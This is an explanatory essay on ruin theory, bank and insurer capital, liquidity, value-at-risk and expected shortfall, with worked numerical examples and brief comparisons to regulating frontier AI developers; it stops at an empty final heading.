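# Ruin Theory and Tail-Risk Rules in Insurance and Banking as Precedents for AI

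## Capital, insolvency and the comparison with AI

Banks and insurers take in other people's money and promise to pay it back, either on demand or after some misfortune. Prudential regulation aims to make them unlikely to break that promise, and to limit the damage to everyone else when one of them does. It draws on ruin theory, the branch of insurance mathematics that computes the chance that an insurer's reserve runs out, and on later tools for measuring tail risks, which are rare and very large losses. Some people who work on the dangers of advanced AI now want to borrow from prudential regulation. Whether they can depends on how banks and insurers earn their money and how they fail.

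### How insurers and banks earn

Insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, and they can invest the money in the meantime. Suppose an insurer collects 100 in premiums, spends 25 on staff and commissions, and eventually pays 72 in claims. It earns 3, plus any return from investing the premiums. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns several insurers, calls the money held between premiums and claims "float". Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Hathaway Chairman Warren Buffett on Insurance Economics and 2004 Results* (2005) gives his account of how Berkshire's float grew from $20 million in 1967, when it bought one insurer, to $46.1 billion.

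If the claims come to 90 and not 72, the insurer has lost 15, and it may take years to find out. Buffett's example is asbestos, where victims reported their losses long after the insurer had sold the policy. Most companies pay for labour and materials before they sell anything, so a manager who charges less than cost soon runs short of cash. An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, so it can charge too little and still have plenty of cash. Buffett drew this contrast again in a letter quoted in Hampden's *Berkshire Hathaway's 2024 results*. Economists call this reversed order of revenue and costs the inversion of the production cycle. *Why do insurers fail* (de Bandt and Overton, 2020) cites earlier research that traces many failures to bad decisions, from negligence to fraud, made several years before the collapse. The paper's own data cover France, Japan, the United Kingdom and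 the United States over about 30 years, with 263 failures by one count and 437 "impairments" by another. In these data, low profits gave warning of failure up to three years ahead among non-life insurers, but only one year ahead among life insurers.

A bank has a timing problem too, because it borrows short and lends long. Depositors can ask for their money today, while a mortgage runs for decades. The bank makes its money from the gap between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, gives an example of how the lending rate covers ordinary losses. A bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. The other 95 must repay the full £100 between them, so each has to pay a little over 5% in interest. If twelve people default, the remaining 88 repay only about £93, leaving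 a shortfall of about £7. Bankers call the average loss the expected loss and anything above it the unexpected loss, which capital is meant to cover.

### Capital and insolvency

A firm's capital is its assets minus its debts. A bank with assets of 100, mostly loans, and debts of 96, mostly deposits, has capital of 4. When a borrower fails to repay, the bank strikes the loan off its assets but still owes its depositors as much as before, so the whole loss comes out of its capital.

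| | At the start | After a loss of 3 | After a loss of 4 | After a loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Debts | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Capital | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A 4% fall in the value of the assets therefore uses up the firm's capital. If the assets fall further, the firm is insolvent, meaning its assets no longer cover what it owes, and some creditors will not be repaid in full. In general, a firm can bear a fall of up to its capital divided by its assets.

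A capital cushion of 4% of assets is realistic. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* reports that British banks had capital of between 2.4% and 3.0% of assets from 1945 to 1958, excluding money that shareholders had promised but not yet paid in, which would add more than two percentage points. Today's international minimum is 3% of a broad measure of the bank's size, plus requirements that depend on how risky its assets are (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025, *Bank regulation and supervision*). A bank's owners have a reason to like thin capital. If they hold capital of 4 against assets of 100, a gain of 1 gives them a 25% return, but if losses exceed 4, the depositors, or whoever has guaranteed the deposits, bear the rest.

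Capital is a source of funding, and Farag and colleagues at the Bank of England warn against picturing it as money held in a vault. A bank funded with 4 from its owners and 96 from depositors lends out both. Depositors must get their money back in full, while shareholders are entitled only to what remains, so a loss reduces the shareholders' stake at once, without any decision by a manager or supervisor. Regulators also count some kinds of debt towards capital requirements, but these absorb losses less well. Ordinary subordinated debt, which ranks behind deposits, bears losses only when the bank goes into liquidation. Hybrid instruments let the bank cancel interest payments in bad times, but Esho and colleagues point out that Credit Suisse kept paying the optional interest on its hybrids through several loss-making quarters before its crisis in 2023.

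### Illiquidity

A bank can also fail while its assets exceed its debts, if it cannot make payments when they fall due. This condition, called illiquidity, differs from insolvency, though one can quickly turn into the other.

Suppose the bank above keeps 10 of its 100 in cash and 90 in loans, and depositors ask for 30. It pays out the 10 and must raise the other 20 by quickly selling loans to buyers who know it is in a hurry. If they pay five sixths of face value, the bank has to sell loans with a face value of 24 to raise 20, and the loss of 4 uses up its capital. If they pay four fifths, it has to sell 25, and the loss of 5 makes it insolvent, although no borrower has missed a payment.

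Depositors who suspect that a bank may run short of money do best to withdraw early, because the first in the queue get paid in full. A bank run happens when many depositors reason this way at once. *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a brief on a model of the British banking system by Covi and Škrinjarić, estimates the effect of this kind of feedback. Using data for 2015 to 2024, it puts the average probability that a bank defaults within a year at 0.7%, and attributes about a third of the risk to amplification, which includes the reactions of banks and their creditors. These are model estimates from years in which no large British bank failed.

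International rules now require banks to own enough easily sold assets to meet 30 days of withdrawals in a moderate crisis. No bank could repay most of its depositors at once, and the rules do not require it. Insurers are less exposed to this risk because policyholders can claim only after an insured event, such as a fire. Life insurance is a partial exception because customers can often cash in their policies, and they do so more in bad economic times.

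### The absorbing state

Insolvency is worse than an ordinary loss because the firm does not recover from it. Mathematicians call a state that a process cannot leave an absorbing state. Suppose a firm with capital of 4 gains 3 in nineteen years out of twenty, loses 10 in the other, and pays its gains out to its owners every year. It makes 2.35 a year on average, but the first bad year makes it insolvent. If each year has an independent one-in-twenty chance of being bad, the firm has a 0.95²⁰ chance of lasting twenty years, or about 36%, and about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. The average includes profits from later years that the firm will probably not survive to earn. Ruin theory studies how these odds change when the firm keeps its gains as a reserve.

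Ruin is not a fully absorbing state for a company, because someone outside it can step in. The Dutch government did this for the insurer Aegon during the 2007–08 crisis, at a cost that de Bandt and Overton put at $3.7 billion. If nobody steps in, the courts divide up what remains, the staff find other jobs and the customers go to a competitor, none of which would happen after human extinction.

### Why the public regulates these firms

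Governments monitor the finances of banks and insurers but not those of restaurants, largely because their creditors differ. A restaurant borrows from a bank, which has the staff and the incentive to read its accounts, but the bank owes its money to thousands of households. Tirole argues in *Financial Regulation*, a 2013 conference paper, that small depositors lack the expertise, information and incentive to monitor a bank's balance sheet, so the state does it for them. He and Mathias Dewatripont had named this argument the representation hypothesis. Plantin and Rochet (2009) make the same case for insurance in *When Insurers Go Bust*. Policyholders are in effect the insurer's lenders but are too scattered to monitor it, so a public authority should do so for them and act as a tough creditor would.

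The hypothesis explains why supervisors oversee even tiny banks whose failure would not spread, and why investment banks, which had no small depositors, long had light rules. It does not explain why the United States government rescued investment banks in 2008. Tirole explains those rescues by the harm that one bank's failure can do to others. A failed bank leaves debts to other banks unpaid, and its forced sales push down the price of assets that others own. Farag and colleagues add that depositors elsewhere may start to wonder whether their own bank made similar loans. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970, and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a rich country cost around 35% of a year's output over three years.

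Economists disagree about whether insurers spread financial distress the way banks do. Some think ordinary insurance poses little danger to the wider system and that the danger comes from the other financial business insurers take on. Japan's wave of life insurance failures after its 1990s slump is evidence for the view that insurers pose a greater danger.

Governments respond to these costs with safety nets such as deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. These create a further reason to regulate, since a bank whose depositors feel safe can take risks at the public's expense. Tirole observes that if safety were the only aim, regulators could simply demand enormous amounts of capital, and Esho and colleagues state that a regime with zero failures is not the objective. The designers of these rules accepted some failures from the start, which matters for anyone applying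 the rules to AI.

### The bodies that write the rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) writes the international standards for banks. In 1974 Franklin National Bank collapsed in the United States, and Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank, failed after losses on foreign currency trading that hurt banks in other countries. That September the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries decided to set up the committee. Its first chairman, George Blunden, said that "our main objective is to help ensure the solvency and liquidity of banks". The committee now has 45 members, all central banks or supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, and it decides by consensus. Under the BCBS's *Charter* its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing its standards into their own law as minimums that they may exceed. The successive sets of standards are called Basel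 I (1988), Basel II (2004) and Basel III (from 2010).

Insurance has a younger and looser counterpart, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), founded in 1994 and also based in Basel. Membership is voluntary and includes supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions. The IAIS's *Insurance Core Principles and Common Framework* (2024) sets minimum requirements for supervising any insurer, from licensing to winding up, and adds further requirements for groups that operate across borders. One supervisor takes responsibility for each of those groups as a whole, and since December 2024 the framework has included a common capital standard for them. National authorities, or individual states in the United States, still do the day-to-day work of inspecting insurers and ordering them to raise more capital.

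### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon until it has better filters and tighter security against theft.

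People look to finance in 2026 because AI poses problems similar to those that banking and insurance rules developed to handle, but in a harsher form. Some of the feared losses from AI cannot be undone, so a developer cannot count on learning from the first one. The record of past losses is short, whereas an insurer pricing house fires has generations of data. Developers largely assess themselves, and the company that writes the framework usually also runs the tests, or chooses who runs them, and decides what the results mean. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* already made much of this argument in 2023, a month after seven American companies had agreed at the White House to regulate themselves. It drew the lesson from finance that self-regulation is necessary but insufficient. It also warned against copying finance's risk measures, which rely on data from past crises that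 AI does not have. It judged the 30 days that banks must be able to survive far too slow as a timescale for an AI emergency, and called for a response within a day.

Capital shows why it is uncertain whether tools from insurance and banking would work for AI. It measures how much a firm can lose before its creditors suffer, but an AI developer could have a great deal of capital and still cause harm that no company's assets would cover. The other tools, from ruin probabilities to stress tests, can be judged the same way, by what each one measured, how it failed in a bad year, and whether an AI developer has anything comparable to measure.

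## The probability that an insurer's reserve runs out

An insurer that keeps its profits builds up a reserve against bad years. In his 1903 doctoral thesis, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described a way to calculate the chance that such a reserve ever runs out. Harald Cramér made the method rigorous in the 1930s. Plantin and Rochet write in *Regulation and Ruin Theory* that most practitioners and regulators have this theory in mind when they think about insurance regulation, partly because some of them trained as actuaries.

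### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The model has few parts, which Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, sets out one by one. The insurer starts with a reserve of u. Premiums come in at a steady rate of c a year. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and the chance of a claim tomorrow is the same whatever happened today. Each claim has a random size with mean μ, independent of the others. After t years the reserve is

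u + ct − (all claims paid so far).

A graph of the reserve climbs in a straight line between claims and drops at each one. Ruin happens when the reserve first falls below zero, and the ruin probability is the chance that this ever happens.

The arithmetic is easier if we measure money in average claims, so that μ is 1. If the average claim is £10,000, a reserve of 10 means £100,000.

### The safety loading

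An insurer with 100 claims a year, of average size 1, expects to pay out 100 a year. The safety loading, θ, is the proportion by which premiums exceed expected claims, so c = (1 + θ)λμ. With θ = 0.2, the insurer collects 120 a year and gains 20 on average. The model leaves out salaries and other costs, so θ here is the loading that remains after the insurer has paid them.

Without a loading, ruin is certain. If premiums are less than expected claims, the reserve shrinks on average and eventually runs out. If premiums equal expected claims, the reserve has no trend, but its random swings grow wider over time, and one of them eventually takes it below zero, however large it was at the start.

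With a positive loading, an insurer's average profit grows faster than its standard deviation. Suppose the insurer above faces claims whose sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which large claims quickly become very rare. After one year it has gained 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. After 25 years it has gained 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 71. The danger is therefore greatest in the early years, and an insurer that survives them may well survive indefinitely. An insurer that starts with no reserve has a ruin probability of 1/(1 + θ), or 83% when θ is 0.2. That formula holds for any distribution of claim sizes.

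### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg found a simple upper limit on the ruin probability:

ruin probability ≤ exp(−Ru).

The number R, which actuaries call the adjustment coefficient, depends on the loading and on the distribution of claim sizes. It is the positive solution of the equation

average of exp(R × claim size) = 1 + (1 + θ)μR.

A higher loading increases R, and more variable claims reduce it. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, describes R as a reverse measure of risk, since each extra unit of reserve multiplies the ruin probability by roughly exp(−R).

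Lemvig's proof follows the quantity exp(−R × reserve) over time. This quantity is close to 0 when the reserve is large, equals 1 when the reserve is zero, and exceeds 1 when the reserve is negative. Premiums lower it steadily, and each claim makes it jump up. R is the one positive number for which these two effects cancel on average, so the quantity's expected value at any later date equals its starting value, exp(−Ru).

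Suppose we stop tracking the quantity at the moment of ruin, if ruin happens. By a theorem of probability, stopping this way does not change its average, which is exp(−Ru). The quantity is above 1 in the cases that end in ruin and above 0 in all others, so its average is larger than the probability of ruin. The probability of ruin is therefore smaller than exp(−Ru).

Exponential claims with mean 1 make a good example, because the equation for R becomes 1/(1 − R) = 1 + (1 + θ)R. With θ = 0.2 the solution is R = 1/6. In this case there is also an exact formula for the ruin probability, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk theory* includes among the basic results:

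ruin probability = (1/1.2) × exp(−u/6).

| Starting reserve | Exact ruin probability | Lundberg's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 31 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Once the insurer has a reserve of 31, adding another 14 cuts its probability of ruin by a factor of ten. Exact formulas for this probability exist for only a few claim distributions, such as the exponential and gamma, which Filip and Zieliński (2023) work through in *Ruin theory in insurance and a comparison of methods*. For most others, actuaries rely on approximations or on upper bounds like Lundberg's.

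### Heavy-tailed claims

In some kinds of insurance, a single claim can be larger than all the others combined. Statisticians call the distribution of such claims heavy-tailed. In a standard example, the Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 and a mean of 1, the chance that a claim exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)², so one claim in 441 is more than 20 times the average. If claims follow an exponential distribution with the same mean, about one in 485 million is that large.

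For Pareto claims, R does not exist, so Lundberg's inequality gives no limit on the probability of ruin. As claims get larger, exp(R × claim size) grows faster than their probability shrinks, so its average is infinite for every positive R. *Some Problems in the Theory of Risk* (Rolski, 2010) uses this property to define heavy tails, and gives the lognormal and Pareto distributions as examples.

A different approximation works when the reserve is large, and it starts from the idea that a single claim causes the ruin. Suppose the average claim is 1, one claim arrives per unit of time and θ is 0.2. The reserve then grows by 0.2 per unit of time, so by time t it is about u + 0.2t. A claim arriving at that moment causes ruin if it is larger than this, which has a probability of 1/(1 + u + 0.2t)². Adding up these probabilities over all future times gives

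ruin probability ≈ 5/(1 + u).

To bring the probability of ruin down to 0.5%, the insurer needs a reserve of about 1,000, compared with 31 for exponential claims with the same mean and loading. Cutting it to 0.05% would take about 10,000. The approximation is useless for small reserves. With no reserve, it gives 500%, while the true figure is 83%. In the encyclopedia entry, Jan Grandell refers readers to a 1982 paper by Paul Embrechts and Noël Veraverbeke for the theory of such large claims.

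The two insurers also fail in different ways. With exponential claims, an insurer with a reserve of 31 fails after a long run of somewhat bad luck, so its managers can see the reserve falling and act. With Pareto claims, the reserve may look healthy until a single claim wipes it out.

With exponential claims, the average shortfall at ruin equals the average claim. With Pareto claims, the reasoning that gave 5/(1 + u) also implies that the shortfall exceeds the entire starting reserve in about half of all ruins. In those cases, an insurer that began with 1,000 would owe over 1,000 more than it could pay.

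### Reinsurance

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. In one common form, the insurer pays each claim up to a fixed amount M, and a reinsurer pays the rest in return for a premium. Rolski mentions that an insurer could choose its contract to minimize the ruin probability.

Capping the claims restores the adjustment coefficient R, so Lundberg's inequality applies again even if the original claims were heavy-tailed. When no claim can exceed M, Chen gives a lower limit for R of (1/M) × ln(1 + θ), where θ is now the loading on the claims that the insurer still pays itself.

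With M set at 20 for the Pareto claims above, the part of a claim over 20 costs about 0.048 per claim on average. If the reinsurer charges twice that, the insurer's expected profit per claim falls by about a quarter, from 0.2 to about 0.152. Solving the equation for R numerically gives about 0.058. By Lundberg's inequality, a reserve of about 92 is then enough to keep the ruin probability below 0.5%, compared with about 1,000 without reinsurance.

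Too much reinsurance, however, makes ruin certain by removing the insurer's loading. At the same price, setting M at 4 would cost the insurer its entire expected profit.

The enormous claims still happen, and the reinsurer has to pay them. It can do so more easily if it collects premiums from many insurers whose large claims do not all come at once. If the reinsurer fails, the insurer is again responsible for the whole claim. Real contracts also usually limit how much the reinsurer pays. If it pays only the part of a claim between 20 and 500, a claim of 2,000 leaves the insurer to pay 1,520.

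### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that claims are independent, but a storm that damages a thousand houses or a design fault in a widely sold product causes many related claims. If every event produces ten equal claims instead of one, the insurer in effect faces claims with a mean of 10, and in the exponential example the reserve it needs for a 0.5% ruin probability rises from 31 to 307. Actuaries can allow for this by counting the storm as one large claim, as Rolski does, but they have to know which claims will occur together.

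The model also assumes that the insurer knows the distribution of claim sizes, but in practice the insurer estimates it from past claims and may be wrong. Suppose an insurer is 95% sure that its average claim is 1, but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1.25. It charges 1.2 per expected claim. If the true figure is 1.25, its premiums do not cover its claims and ruin is certain, so its overall ruin probability is at least 5%, however large its reserve. With a reserve of 31 it is about 5.5%, eleven times what the insurer would calculate if it assumed the average was 1. *Aggregation of Dependent Risks in Mixtures of Exponential Distributions and Extensions* (2017) contains formulas for averages of this kind, in which all claims share one uncertain parameter. The problem is worse for new risks with few past claims, such as AI.

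An insurer that discovers its mistake can raise its prices, which the basic model does not allow. Grandell lists premiums that respond to results as one of the main extensions, with a higher loading when the reserve is low. Suppose losses have reduced the exponential insurer's reserve to 10, giving a ruin probability of 15.7%. Raising the loading from 0.2 to 0.3 would cut that to 7.7%. But customers can leave, and Rolski notes that competitors' prices often determine what an insurer can charge. Higher prices also cannot help if a single claim has already caused ruin.

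In the model, the reserve grows forever if the insurer survives, but Lemvig points out that most shareholders would want some of the money paid out as dividends. If the insurer pays out everything above a fixed level, ruin is certain in the long run, as it is for a firm that pays out all its gains every year. The low ruin probabilities in the table above assume that owners leave the profits in the reserve. It is hard to say what would correspond to a growing reserve for humanity.

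Owners can also put money in, which makes the model too pessimistic. Rolski treats u as the amount that a company is willing to risk in one branch of its business, so ruin means only that it must take drastic action there. Whether the owners pay to continue depends on the size of the shortfall. An insurer that gains 20 a year might find new investors after a shortfall of 1, but after a shortfall of 1,000 those investors would have to wait 50 years to get their money back.

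Finally, the model covers only insurance claims, but insurers also lose money on investments and through rising costs. *The Solvency Margin in Non-Life Insurance Companies* objects to basing capital requirements on ruin probabilities alone, because the same capital must also absorb those losses.

### From a lifetime to one year

European officials became interested in ruin theory while drafting common insurance rules in the 1960s. De Jongh (1966) wrote *The Insurer's Ruin* to explain the problem to non-mathematicians on a committee studying how to measure insurers' solvency. The formulas that governments adopted were much cruder. A British law of 1967 required insurers to have spare assets equal to 10% of the previous year's premiums, plus another 10% of the first £2.5 million. An insurer with premiums of £10 million therefore needed £1.25 million. Stewart noted in *The Assessment of Solvency*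 that nobody had stated what probability of ruin this rule, or the similar one planned for the Common Market, was meant to allow.

Stewart wanted better statistics, but he did not want supervisors to calculate the chance of ruin over all time. That calculation assumes that an insurer keeps selling policies forever and that no supervisor intervenes, so it leads to a somewhat larger reserve than necessary. In practice, supervisors look at an insurer's accounts regularly and can step in. Stewart thought a test should cover the policies the insurer has already sold and perhaps one more year of new ones, enough to keep it safe while supervisors check its finances.

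Lifetime calculations are also very sensitive to the loading, and nobody can forecast the loading decades ahead. In the exponential example, a 0.5% ruin probability requires a reserve of 31 with a loading of 0.2, but 110 with a loading of 0.05 and 534 with a loading of 0.01. Malinovskii (2020), in *Value-at-Risk substitute for non-ruin capital is fallacious and redundant*, objects that insurers often let prices fall for some years without disaster to the break-even point, where the required reserve becomes infinite.

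The horizon makes a large difference to the reserve an insurer needs. For an insurer with 100 claims a year and a loading of 0.2, the approximate figures are:

| | Exponential claims | Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for a 0.5% chance of ruin at any time in the future | 31 | 1,000 |
| Reserve for a 0.5% chance of a deficit at the end of one year | 19 | 130 |

In practice, insurers' solvency came to be tested over about one year. According to the *Stolyarov Exam 7 IAA Study Guide*, the International Actuarial Association's *A Global Framework for Insurer Solvency Assessment* judged that horizon reasonable for testing an insurer's current position. The guide also reports the association's view that extreme requirements would discourage investors from putting money into insurance. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, requires a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over one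 year.

Malinovskii accepts the one-year horizon but criticizes how Solvency II measures risk over it. The directive's preamble refers to ruin, but the article that sets the requirement uses value-at-risk, which in his model depends only on the insurer's position at the end of the year. An insurer could fall into deficit in June and recover by December, and the year-end test would miss the deficit. In his example, premiums exactly cover the 200 expected claims. Keeping the chance of ruin at any point in the period to 5% takes a reserve of 40, but his approximation for the year-end test at the same 5% level gives only about 33.

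This objection matters less when claims are heavy-tailed. *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-driven Insurance Risk Models under Heavy Tails* (2026) proves that, for large reserves, the ruin probability over a fixed period depends only on the insurer's position at the end of that period. A claim large enough to exhaust such a reserve leaves a deficit that a few months of premiums are very unlikely to fill.

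Neither version of the one-year test covers slow losses, such as the asbestos claims that took decades to appear. International standards therefore also look further ahead, and in 2007 the IAIS adopted the principle that solvency rules should address an insurer's ability to pay in both the short and the longer term. Many insurers must now also assess their own solvency over several years, and *Why ruin theory should be of interest for insurance practitioners* (Loisel and Gerber, 2012) applies ruin theory to that task. Researchers also still use the lifetime calculation. *On Capital Allocation for a Risk Measure Derived from Ruin Theory* (Delsing, Mandjes and colleagues, 2021) defines an insurer's capital as the smallest starting reserve that keeps its lifetime ruin probability below a chosen limit, and examines how to divide that capital among its lines of business.

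## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The value-at-risk (VaR) measure in Solvency II came from banking, where trading desks buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. A desk makes or loses money every day, so its managers want to know how much it could lose by tomorrow or next week, which a lifetime ruin probability doesn't show. VaR became the usual measure of this risk in the 1990s, and bank regulators now want to replace it with expected shortfall (ES).

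### Definitions

The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. In symbols, for a loss L and a confidence level α,

VaR = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α.

If a desk's one-day 99% VaR is £1 million, it should lose more than £1 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

The 99% ES is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which equals the average of the VaRs at all confidence levels from 99% to 100%. Insurers call ES tail value-at-risk.

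Suppose two desks break even on 97% of days and lose 10 on 2% of days. On the remaining 1%, desk A loses 12 and desk B loses 1,000. Both have a 99% VaR of 10, because each has a 1% chance of losing more than that. The 99% ES is 12 for desk A and 1,000 for desk B. A manager who knows only the VaR knows how often losses will exceed 10, but not how large they will be when they do.

Traders can take advantage of this. A trader who sells protection against an event that has a 0.9% chance of happening collects a fee on most days, and the possible payout does not raise the 99% VaR.

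### Two bonds

VaR has another defect when a firm combines risks. Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. An investor can hold one such bond, or two whose defaults are independent.

| | One bond | Two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing nothing | 96% | 92.16% |
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 7.68% |
| Chance of losing 200 | none | 0.16% |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 100 |
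| 95% ES | 80 | 103.2 |

One bond has a 95% VaR of 0 because the chance of any loss is below 5%. With two such bonds, the chance of some loss rises to 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though each bond alone has a VaR of 0.

The ES is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, these are the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the ES is 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16% in which both bonds default and 4.84% in which one does, so the ES is 103.2. This is below the 160 total for the two bonds separately, so by this measure holding them together is less risky.

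Some textbooks instead define ES as the average loss when the loss is at least as large as the VaR. This gives the same answer for smooth distributions, but in this example it gives 4 for each bond and about 102 for the pair.

### Coherence

A measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made this one of four properties that a "coherent" risk measure must have. The other three are:

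- Monotonicity: a position that never loses less than another has at least as much risk.
- Homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk-free condition: adding an amount of cash to a position reduces its risk by that amount.

VaR has these three properties but is not subadditive. A 95% VaR limit of 50 would let a trader put any amount of money into one of the bonds above but not hold 100 of each, so it would push the trader towards concentration. A bank could also reduce its total requirement to zero by putting the two bonds in separate subsidiaries.

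The paper also shows that every coherent measure equals the largest expected loss across some set of scenarios, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. For the 95% ES, the set contains every scenario that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it really is. The worst scenario for one bond raises the chance of default from 4% to 80%, for an expected loss of 80. The worst scenario for the pair raises the chance of a double default from 0.16% to 3.2% and gives the other 96.8% to a single default, for an expected loss of 103.2.

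This form explains why ES is subadditive. ES for the two bonds held together uses one scenario for both, while ES for each bond alone uses that bond's worst scenario. The expected loss in the shared scenario therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two separate maximums.

Wang and Zitikis (2020) add that ES includes no diversification benefit when risks move in lockstep. If the two bonds always default together, the pair has a 4% chance of losing 200 and an ES of 160, twice that of one bond. Its 95% VaR is 0, so by that measure the pair is safer than two independent bonds.

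VaR is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution, and for many heavy-tailed losses at high enough confidence levels. Subadditivity tends to fail for portfolios with rare, large losses, such as bonds, options the bank has sold and catastrophe insurance, where regulators most need a good measure. Some critics also object to homogeneity, because the holder of a very large position may be unable to sell it without pushing down the price.

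### From RiskMetrics to the Basel rules

In 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its method for calculating VaR, and gave away the estimates of volatility and correlation that other firms needed to use it. The basic version assumed that market returns were normally distributed. If a desk holds £10 million of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, one standard deviation is £100,000. Under that assumption, the one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 times that amount, or about £233,000.

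In 1993 the Basel Committee (then spelled Basle) proposed a standard formula for trading risks. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee agreed. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the conditions. A bank had to calculate a 99% VaR every day for a ten-day price move, using at least one year of data. Its capital charge was the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher.

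The committee let banks convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, though for options it allowed this only temporarily. The £233,000 one-day VaR becomes about £736,000 over ten days, and applying the multiplier gives a charge of about £2.2 million on the £10 million of shares.

Many banks thought the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The committee replied that real price changes have fatter tails than a normal distribution, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. A mathematical argument also supports a multiplier close to three. For any symmetric distribution, the chance of a loss more than 7.07 standard deviations above the mean is at most 1%. Three times the normal 99% VaR is about 7 standard deviations, so the multiplier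 roughly covers the error if the true distribution is symmetric but not normal, provided that the bank has estimated the standard deviation correctly.

In December the Basle Committee (1996) reported tests on the actual portfolios of major banks. Internal models generally produced a lower capital charge than the standard formula, even with the multiplier of three. The committee welcomed this as a reward for better risk management, but the lower charge also gave banks a financial reason to prefer their own models. Basel II later let banks use their own models for loans as well.

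### Backtesting

A supervisor can check a VaR model by counting exceedances, the days on which the bank lost more than its one-day VaR. Over 250 trading days, a correct 99% model should produce about 2.5 of them. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with up to four exceedances kept the multiplier of three. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceedances and then in steps to four at ten, when the supervisor presumed that the model was faulty.

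The test is weak because it relies on so few events. A correct model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceedances in a year. If a model's "99%" VaR is really a 98% VaR, losses exceed it twice as often as they should, but the model still has about a 44% chance of producing four or fewer exceedances, which brings no penalty. The test also doesn't measure the size of the losses, so desks A and B above would get the same result.

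Backtesting works only because trading desks record a profit or loss every day. Solvency II's 99.5% one-year standard implies a loss beyond the threshold once in 200 years on average, so supervisors cannot check it by backtesting. An AI developer that estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe would have the same problem.

### The move to expected shortfall

In 2007–08, banks' trading losses far exceeded what their VaR models had implied. The Basel Committee responded with new market-risk rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019. Banks that use internal models must now calculate a 97.5% ES instead of a 99% VaR.

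The committee chose 97.5% for ES because, for a normal distribution, the 97.5% ES (2.34 standard deviations) almost equals the 99% VaR (2.33). The two differ when the tail is heavy. For the Pareto distribution used earlier for insurance claims, the 97.5% ES is about 11.7 and the 99% VaR is 9.

Other changes may matter as much as the new measure. Banks must calibrate ES to a period of market stress and assume that hard-to-sell positions take longer than ten days to exit. They calculate a separate charge for defaults. Each trading desk needs its own approval and must pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the results its risk model explains with those its pricing systems produce. If there are too few real prices for a risk, the bank must leave it out of its ES model and hold extra capital for it.

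In early December 2026 the new capital requirements did not yet apply in the EU, the UK or the US:

| | Standard formula | Internal models (ES) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 | the same |
| UK | January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| US | proposed in March 2026, no start date | the same |

The EU had already postponed the rules twice, largely because the United States had not adopted them. EU law allowed no third delay, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) softened the rules for three years. A bank whose capital requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, and failing the attribution test has no effect on capital. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had three months to object, or six if they extended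 the period. In December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was still working on permanent changes.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also proposed in June 2026 to use the attribution test only for monitoring during the first three years. The American proposal would replace the current VaR-based measure with one based on ES, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finalize the rules shortly, but it gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

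Few banks have chosen to use ES models even where they can. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both opted for the standard formula. In Europe, the June relief did little to change banks' minds, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). Banks adopted internal models when the 1996 rules made them cheaper, but most have avoided them under the new rules, which demand more data and more tests. As a result, there is little evidence yet of how ES-based capital requirements perform in a crisis.

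### The objection that ES is hard to test

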